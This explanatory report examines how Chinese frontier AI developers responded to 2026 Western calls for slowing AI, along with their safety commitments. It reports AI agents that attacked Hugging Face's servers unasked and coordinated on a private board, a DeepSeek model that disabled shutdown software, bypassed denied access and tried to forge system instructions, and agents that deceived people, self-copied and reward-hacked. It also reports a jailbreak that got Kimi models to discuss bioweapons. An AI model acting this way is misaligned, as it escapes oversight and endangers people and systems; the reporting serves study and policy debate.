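# How Chinese Frontier AI Developers Respond to Western Warnings about AI Risk

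## The companies, the warnings and the Chinese institutions involved

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. In 2026 the heads of several American developers began publicly calling for slower progress because they feared that AI systems were improving faster than anyone's ability to control them. By the middle of September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all backed a slowdown. Their Chinese counterparts said almost nothing. Mint, relaying Bloomberg, reported that senior executives in China's AI sector have generally not advocated slower development as a safety measure. The most prominent Chinese responses were hostile statements from the Foreign Ministry and the state press.

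The Chinese companies also did not slow their work. Nikkei counted 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies in September alone, according to *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese press report from 聯合新聞網. BenchLM, an evaluation site cited in the same report, counts only large language models. It recorded 2 releases from eight Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. These counts show no sign of a pause, but they are a crude measure because a small, cheap variant counts as much as a flagship, and Chinese companies were concentrating on small models at the time.

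A company that says little or nothing in public about frontier risk may still do safety work. It can test its models thoroughly and publish none of the results.

### The nine developers

Analysts most often count nine Chinese frontier developers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet groups for which AI is one business among several. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun are younger companies that exist mainly to build models. Other companies could be included. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the phone maker Xiaomi had one of the five most used models in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) adds Meituan, a food-delivery platform that claims to have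 trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips.

Most of the nine publish weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, for at least some of their models. Anyone can download, run, study and modify an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model such as ChatGPT only through its owner's service. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) compares an open model to a published recipe and a closed one to a restaurant dish. The comparison makes open-weight models sound more open than they are, since their developers often keep the training data private. The important difference for safety is that nobody can recall published weights. Copies stay in circulation even if a dangerous capability is discovered after release, and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards away. Defenders of openness, including Nvidia's chief executive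 Jensen Huang, answer that outside researchers can audit an open model and build defences against its flaws.

By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Baidu long kept its models closed but has since released the weights of some flagships.

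The companies also differ in who finances them. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised over a billion dollars by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Moonshot and DeepSeek still depend on private investors. In October, NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cited reports of a Moonshot funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and a nearly complete $12 billion round for DeepSeek.

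| Company | Founder or owner | Leading recent model | Weights | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Jack Ma and partners | Qwen flagship of August 2026, about 2.4 trillion parameters | Many Qwen models open, some flagships closed | Listed |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | Seed 2.0 (early 2026) | Mostly closed | Private |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng and partners | Hunyuan series | Partly open | Listed |
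| Baidu | Robin Li | Ernie 5.0 (early 2026) | Partly open | Listed |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, through his hedge fund | V4-Pro; V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Open | Private |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | Private |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tsinghua University researchers | GLM-5.2 (June 2026); GLM-5.3-FlashX (September 2026) | Mostly open | Listed |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | M3.1-Flash-Preview (September 2026) | Mostly open | Listed |
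| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Step 3.5 Flash (early 2026) | Partly open | Private in early 2026 |

These companies' views on a slowdown matter because they are not far behind their American competitors. Moonshot's own tests place Kimi K3 among the world's top three models, and Gordon reports that one independent ranking put it first at its launch. By October, however, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis still ranked the best American models ahead. The gap is small enough that an American slowdown without Chinese participation could close it, a point that American opponents of a slowdown emphasize.

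### The warnings, from 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known early warning, a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did several Chinese academics, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu.

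The statement did not ask anyone to slow down. Others called for a slowdown that year, but Amodei thought the idea made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind.

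One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so the people in charge have less and less time to find out what they have built. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro had warned of this in June 2026, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

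Observers disagree about how far the process has gone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes this exchange. It also distinguishes using AI to improve AI, which researchers have long done, from the much narrower and far more dangerous practice of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. METR's finding is evidence that progress has sped up, which is compatible with people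 remaining in charge.

The other development was an incident between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's servers during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation but exchanged messages on a board of their own.

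The incident made fears of what specialists call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, more credible. It was not a full case, because OpenAI contained the agents and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally wayward but more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is a well-placed observer, but nobody has a measurement to compare with his forecast.

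More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies reacted before their employers did. In late July they signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to help pace the industry. Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei took up the word in his essay of 12 September, and was careful to say that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

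1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

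The essay also called on Washington to tighten the restrictions that hold back Chinese developers, which strongly influenced how it was received in China. Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a hostile account in the Chinese state press. Altman followed with a statement on 14 September, quoted in Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026), that every frontier company must act responsibly as progress accelerates.

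A second round came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The most concrete is the speed limit, which would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* explains. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

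On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Altman and Amodei both said that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. The Free Press Journal reported that by early December senior Chinese advisers had rejected the renewed call at a forum in Hong Kong. The Chinese companies, for the most part, had still not commented.

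### Disagreement within the West

The "Western warnings" come from some companies, their employees and the researchers around them, and do not represent American policy. President Trump telephoned Huang in September to say that the US must beat China in AI, and called the fears about safety a "hoax". *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to Reuters, as cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

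The industry is divided too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Huang's best-documented disagreement with Anthropic and OpenAI is about open models. In July, when both companies were warning about the risks of cheap Chinese open models, he argued that American firms should not be afraid to use them, as Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, find Amodei's proposals too weak and want to outlaw superintelligent AI.

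Refusing to endorse a slowdown is common in both China and the United States, where the president and the head of Meta have also declined to do so. The Chinese industry differs in how few of its leaders have argued publicly for or against one.

### *Anquan* and the Chinese institutions

The word *anquan* (安全) causes a good deal of confusion in statements by Chinese companies and officials because it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security, which includes protection from outside attacks, control of information and the stability of the state. English translators have to choose between the two. The Chinese name of the committee that wrote the national AI "safety" governance framework contains the same word, but there the standard translation is "cybersecurity". A company that reports heavy investment in AI *anquan* may therefore mean tests for loss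 of control, protection of customers' data, or filters that keep forbidden political content out of a chatbot's answers, and readers need the details of the claim to tell which.

Frontier risk is not a taboo subject in official China. On 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry accused American executives of fearmongering, the authorities released an updated version of that framework. The update states that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and that the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Fear of raising a forbidden topic therefore cannot fully explain the companies' silence.

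Six Chinese bodies matter for what follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main AI regulator.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts technical rules under the CAC's guidance and wrote the September framework.
- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is a state-linked industry body through which companies have made safety commitments.
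- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry, and its staff do much of the AIIA's work.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutes that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds its own models and studies frontier risks.

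## What the developers have said and declined to say

In September 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC asked several Chinese AI companies about the calls for a slowdown. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent declined to comment, according to wallstreet-online's *China ignoriert die KI-Warnungen aus den USA*, a German account of CNBC's report.

Responses from Chinese companies and their leaders fall into five kinds: no statement, refusal to comment, dismissal of the warnings, conditional agreement, and active engagement with the risks. Most of the nine frontier developers have either made no statement or refused to comment. But the same company can respond differently to different questions. In September, Moonshot would not discuss the slowdown, but in October it announced that it had deliberately weakened its newest model's hacking skills.

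### Questions without answers

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which AI agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. The agents all ran on Chinese models, though Chinese companies had not built all of the agents. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu did not respond to requests for comment. The questions were about these companies' own products, so the companies could not treat them as an American dispute.

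DeepSeek also gave no immediate response in October, when Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. This is weaker evidence of unwillingness to comment, because "no immediate response" may only mean that DeepSeek had not replied by the reporter's deadline.

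| Company | CNBC, on the slowdown | Reuters, on agents' behaviour | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Declined to comment | No reply | General assurances; technical papers |
| ByteDance | Not listed | Not listed | None reported |
| Tencent | Declined to comment | Not listed | General assurances |
| Baidu | Not listed | Not listed | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | No reply | General assurances; technical papers; one engineer's dismissal |
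| Moonshot | Declined to comment | No reply | Safety review; limits on hacking skills |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Declined to comment | No reply | Founder's letter and stated goals |
| MiniMax | Declined to comment | Not listed | Technical posts |
| StepFun | Not listed | Not listed | None reported |

ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun appear on neither list. Reporters may never have approached them, so their silence tells us less than Tencent's refusal does.

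SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted five of nine founders or chief executives, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, as having said nothing in public on frontier safety. The count depends on how widely the researchers searched and on what they accepted as a statement about frontier safety, which is hard to decide because the Chinese word *anquan* is so broad.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have offered general assurances that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. Mint reports that DeepSeek describes safety assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) throughout development. It also reports that Alibaba's Qwen team lists reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight as its principles, and that Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations.

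DeepSeek gives more specific advice on agents. It recommends restricting their permissions, isolating complex tasks, and requiring a person's approval for significant operations. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to whoever runs the agent. A company could publish any of these assurances whether or not it favored a slowdown.

### Dismissals

The business people who did speak to CNBC do not run any of the nine. Ray Von founded and heads OpenPie, a Tencent-backed start-up that helps businesses use AI securely on their internal data. He thought the debate about AI risk was exaggerated, and said that people in China paid it little attention because American executives had said such things before. He added that the executives should simply do it, presumably meaning that they should slow down if they believed what they said.

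Von worried instead that talk of ever more capable models distracted from a problem facing business customers. He said they had seen gains in productivity, but nothing that quickly made them money or cut their costs. Alex Lu, the founder of LSY Consulting, described Anthropic's statements as marketing. He said Chinese companies care less about having the most impressive model than about putting AI to practical use, and that one of their central difficulties is that models invent answers.

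A third founder, Renjie Guo, told CNBC that American companies began issuing warnings once Chinese companies had built excellent AI, and that he did not think this was a coincidence, according to Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar*. The dates only partly support him. Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, before the Chinese authorities had cleared the first domestic rivals to ChatGPT for general release. Amodei's call for a slowdown came about two months after the launch of Kimi K3, but also two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing alone does not show whether Chinese competition or the attack prompted it.

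Among the nine developers, the closest to a dismissal came from a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models. Speaking for himself and not the company, he rejected the slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, NDTV Profit reported, citing Nikkei Asia. His objection does not address whether AI agents are dangerous, and someone who believes they are could still object to two American companies deciding who may use them.

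### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, took the warnings more seriously and drew an unexpected conclusion from them. Huawei is not one of the nine, but it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment they use to train their models. Xu spoke to reporters at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September, five days after Amodei published his essay.

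Huawei's Xu said that perhaps only American developers know how advanced their models are, because they have so much computing power, and that they may therefore perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also called for balancing AI development with managing its risks.

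Xu hedged nearly every step of his argument with a "maybe". In the first half, he allowed that the American executives might be describing something they had really seen, which was kinder to them than the official line. That same week, the state newspaper China Daily had called the appeals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xu's position amounts to conditional agreement with the warnings, since he accepts that the danger may exist at a level of capability that China has not reached.

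It is harder to see why this is a reason to go faster. If developers notice certain dangers only when those dangers appear, a country some months behind has that time to prepare, and Xu would give it up. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls acceleration the wrong answer on both sides of the Pacific.

Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he thought the models were still too weak for anyone to learn much from them. Xu could give the same reason for wanting to press on. It would make some sense if Chinese models were still at that stage, so much depends on whether Chinese developers have begun to see the behaviour that worries the Americans.

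Huawei would sell more equipment in a faster race, but this commercial interest probably matters less than one might suppose. Xu said on the same day that the company could not make enough to meet existing demand.

### Liang Wenfeng and the "untrustworthy" agents

DeepSeek supplied some of the missing evidence two days later. *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* (范, 2026) reports that on 19 September the company submitted a paper about the system in which it trains and tests its agents, with more than 130 authors and Liang Wenfeng listed last. The system runs sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can execute commands and change files without affecting anything outside. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single unit of the system spans around 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

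The sentence that attracted attention, "Agent execution is untrustworthy," is sixth in a list of seven facts that the system's designers had to account for. It comes between the wide variety of software environments and the need to survive interruptions. The authors explain that agents may corrupt file systems, exhaust resources or interfere with other components, disrupting whatever else is running on the same machine. Computer scientists routinely call code "untrusted" when nobody has vetted it. Thorbecke describes the paper as a blunt warning about agents' behaviour, which makes an engineering requirement sound like a public statement on AI risk.

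Besides clumsy software, the authors discuss reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing the task. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers including Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. It learned to outscore human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

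范 reported that DeepSeek's agents looked for unexpected ways to get the answers to their tasks, and that some of their other actions damaged the environment they were working in. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared the technical papers of several Chinese companies and judged DeepSeek the most forthcoming. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that a DeepSeek model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other routes after the company had denied it access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

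In the trade press, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) presented the findings as a new safety challenge for model developers. DeepSeek's engineers seem to agree, at least about the practical side. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's paper on its September model, lists containing misbehaviour by increasingly capable agents as one of four main bottlenecks in running agents at very large scale.

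None of this is nearly as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and Colville found no Chinese paper that describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. But OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary cause of that attack, and DeepSeek has encountered reward hacking in its own training. Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive such risks fits poorly with what DeepSeek's engineers were writing that week.

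The remedies described in the paper are technical. The developers cut the sandboxes off from the training servers, except for a single permitted path, and control which outside sites each sandbox can reach. They also authorise some agents to create sub-projects, hand on part of their computing quota and grant permissions to others, under the same rules as a human user and within the limits of the parent project.

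DeepSeek is also setting up a cycle in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and the resulting stronger agents build more. 范 says the reason is that people cannot build enough environments by hand. This is a modest case of AI helping to build AI, which Amodei wants to subject to speed limits.

Timing may partly explain why SemiAnalysis found that Liang had made no public statement, even though his name is on a paper. SemiAnalysis's review of model releases ended on 15 September, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. DeepSeek submitted the paper four days later. If the search for founders' statements stopped on the same day as the review, the paper came too late to be included.

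One name among more than 130 on a paper about computing infrastructure would be poor evidence of that person's views on frontier safety in any case, and none of the design problems the paper lists concerns whether the industry should slow down.

Liang's reserve also predates this dispute. When he gave a long interview to a Chinese business outlet in 2024, the interviewer introduced DeepSeek as the most discreet of China's seven large-model start-ups. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translated the interview, noted that the company's mission statement described exploring artificial general intelligence out of curiosity and did not mention safety.

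### Zhipu's stated ambitions

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, is less guarded than Liang about his company's goals. Colville reports that Tang has said Zhipu is aiming for artificial superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, the developments that most alarm Amodei. This makes it difficult to read Zhipu's refusal to talk to CNBC as quiet sympathy for a slowdown. It does not prove that Tang thinks these developments are safe, since the American companies are also building the technology they warn about.

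Tang's internal letter of 11 July 2026, one of the few exceptions to the founders' silence, was written too early to be a response to the autumn's appeals. The attack on Hugging Face began the same day, and nobody had yet disclosed it. The employees' letter in the United States came some weeks later, and Amodei's essay came two months later.

Zhipu set up a public ledger of security flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found in other people's software. The company said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, but later took it down. It now says on its website that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that companies can disclose such findings only as far as the government lets them. Chinese rules do govern how companies report software flaws, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that Zhipu itself wanted to keep quiet. After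 a separate incident led to a review of its security, the company said that it welcomed scrutiny.

### Moonshot's review and its limits on hacking

Moonshot has gone further than the others in responding to specific criticism, although only after some prompting. In July the security-testing company Mindgard found that it could jailbreak two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, by using elaborate instructions to get them to ignore the limits their developer had built in. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would have been practically useful, but objected that the safeguards had allowed such conversations at all.

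Mindgard notified Moonshot on 27 July, sent more information about a week later, and published its report on 12 September. Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC contacted it for comment, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's report. The company then said it welcomed independent assessment, began an internal review and opened talks with Mindgard.

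In its correspondence, Moonshot said that its models usually refuse such requests in internal tests. That is probably true, but it does not answer the criticism. A jailbreak is a search for unusual wording that works where ordinary requests fail, so a model can refuse most ordinary requests and still be vulnerable. Any fix would also be incomplete, because Moonshot cannot recall the weights it has already published.

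Moonshot addressed this problem at an earlier stage, during the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. It removed data about cyber attacks and cyber security from the training material and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot called Kimi K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

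The company also said it aims not to publish weights that would push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" outward, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A Chinese frontier developer has thus acknowledged that a model can be too dangerous to publish in full, and has described what it did in response. Leaving knowledge out of a model is also a sturdier safeguard than training it to refuse, because there is less knowledge to extract if a user removes the refusals.

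The principle has gaps, however. Moonshot stated it as an aim, not a promise. If other developers' models become better at hacking, the limit rises and Moonshot could release more capable models. The company offered no measurement that outsiders could use to tell whether a model had crossed the limit. The principle also covers only hacking, whereas Mindgard's complaint was about biological weapons and assassinations.

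Moonshot's motives are uncertain too. The week before, the Chinese government had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws. The measures were still a draft open to public comment, and Moonshot must have begun changing its training data well before they appeared. But because Moonshot publishes its weights worldwide, it had good reason to show that it was not exporting a tool for cyberattacks. In the same announcement it defended open models, arguing that they help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems.

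### How much the silence reveals

Part of the explanation may be that these companies seldom answer foreigners' questions about sensitive subjects. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, asked DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba about their data sources, their moderation policies and the resemblance between their chatbots' answers and the official Chinese narrative. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer. An Alibaba spokesperson replied that the company was working to "explore and build governance capabilities", according to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese companies have far stronger reasons to avoid talking about censorship than about runaway agents, but it suggests that a refusal to discuss the slowdown may be partly habit.

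The companies tell the general public very little about misbehaving agents but tell other engineers a fair amount, so silence in the press does not mean that a company is unaware of the problem. Alibaba declined to speak to CNBC, but its Qwen team concluded in a June paper that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" and follows inevitably from training a model hard on an imperfect goal. Moonshot has written that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early tests because more capable agents explore more aggressively. MiniMax has been candid about models that cheat at mathematical proofs, but Colville found nothing from the company on whether they also try to leave their sandboxes.

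An executive who stays silent may also support a slowdown privately. The silence shows only that none of the companies CNBC approached was willing to be quoted in favour of slowing down, even in the vague terms that would have carried the least risk for them.

Employees' views are even harder to determine. According to The Straits Times, whistleblowing staff and senior executives have not called for a slowdown at Chinese companies as they have at American ones. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, so their engineers would take a larger personal risk by speaking up than engineers at American companies would. The lack of public protest is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

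The Chinese developers' silence is least informative about accidents, because their public record might look the same whether or not one had happened. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, before OpenAI published its own account. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, like American law, do not require them to tell the public. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's.

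## The safety commitments Chinese companies have signed

Four of the five companies that refused to discuss the slowdown with CNBC (Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax) had already signed a set of Chinese industry commitments on safety. Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed it too, and Zhipu and MiniMax also signed an international set. Moonshot and StepFun signed neither. A signature is a poor guide to how careful a company is, because Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the most concrete precautions that any of the nine companies has described.

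### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic joined the same day, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists no later additions.

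AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give examples, and state in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text does not list the severe risks, so each company decides whether to include, say, biological weapons.

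Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments, and none is Chinese. The eight signatories not on the list are Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

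Judging by METR's list, all three Chinese signatories failed to do what they had promised, as did five of the 17 others. The list is partly out of date, since it includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and METR could have missed a document published only in Chinese.

### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024 the AIIA, the state-linked industry alliance, launched its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments with 17 signatories. Seven of the nine frontier developers signed, with ByteDance doing so through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other ten signatories were Huawei, 01.AI, Ant, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English text, which mistranslates DeepSeek's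 name as "DeepQuest".

The signatories made six promises:

1. They will appoint a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and take appropriate safety measures when they release open-source models.
2. Experts will red-team models before each release or update. For large models, the priority is general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
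3. They will protect training data from poisoning (deliberate corruption by an attacker), encrypt business data and control access to it.
4. They will monitor their hardware and software, run regular penetration tests and prepare for security incidents.
5. They will disclose their safety measures and tell the public about each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks.
6. They will study risks in frontier applications such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

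Much of this is ordinary corporate security, which is consistent with the word *anquan* meaning both "safety" and "security". Only the sixth promise comes close to addressing the dangers that worry Amodei, and it commits companies to do research but not to act on the results.

CAICT, the AIIA's secretariat, presented a revised version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces it in Chinese and English. A new seventh promise covers international exchange of experience and best practice. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and preventing abuse in high-risk settings, but the drafters removed its mention of agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The revision therefore puts more emphasis on misuse by people and less on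 systems that escape control.

Five more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 22: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They make phones, network equipment and security products, and none is a frontier AI developer. That month, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a stronger statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for verifiable red lines. These details come from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter by a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China.

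CAICT said it would follow up on the commitments through disclosure and testing. It had begun collecting examples of good practice in March 2025, and by July it had published summaries of 43. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and uninformative about individual companies. CAICT also tests models itself, and in February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and CAICT has historically published its results without naming the models, so readers cannot match a poor result to a company that signed the commitments.

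There are some signs of activity. In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. The first promise requires a dedicated team, but nothing links ByteDance's decision to the pledge it had signed almost two years earlier.

### How far the promises converged

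Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging on the same safety promises. The table compares the Seoul text with the AIIA's original text, the version he was working from.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialist teams | Close |
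| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with priority to reliability in ordinary uses | Partial |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines that each company defines | Weak |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | None | None |
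| Published safety framework | Due by February 2025 | None | None |
| Public information | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, and how the company carries out its promises | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, risks and safety measures | Close |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of data, software and hardware, with incident response | Partial |
| Open models | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures | None |
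| Research | Societal risks of frontier models | Bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots | Partial |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders", with no procedure | Weak |

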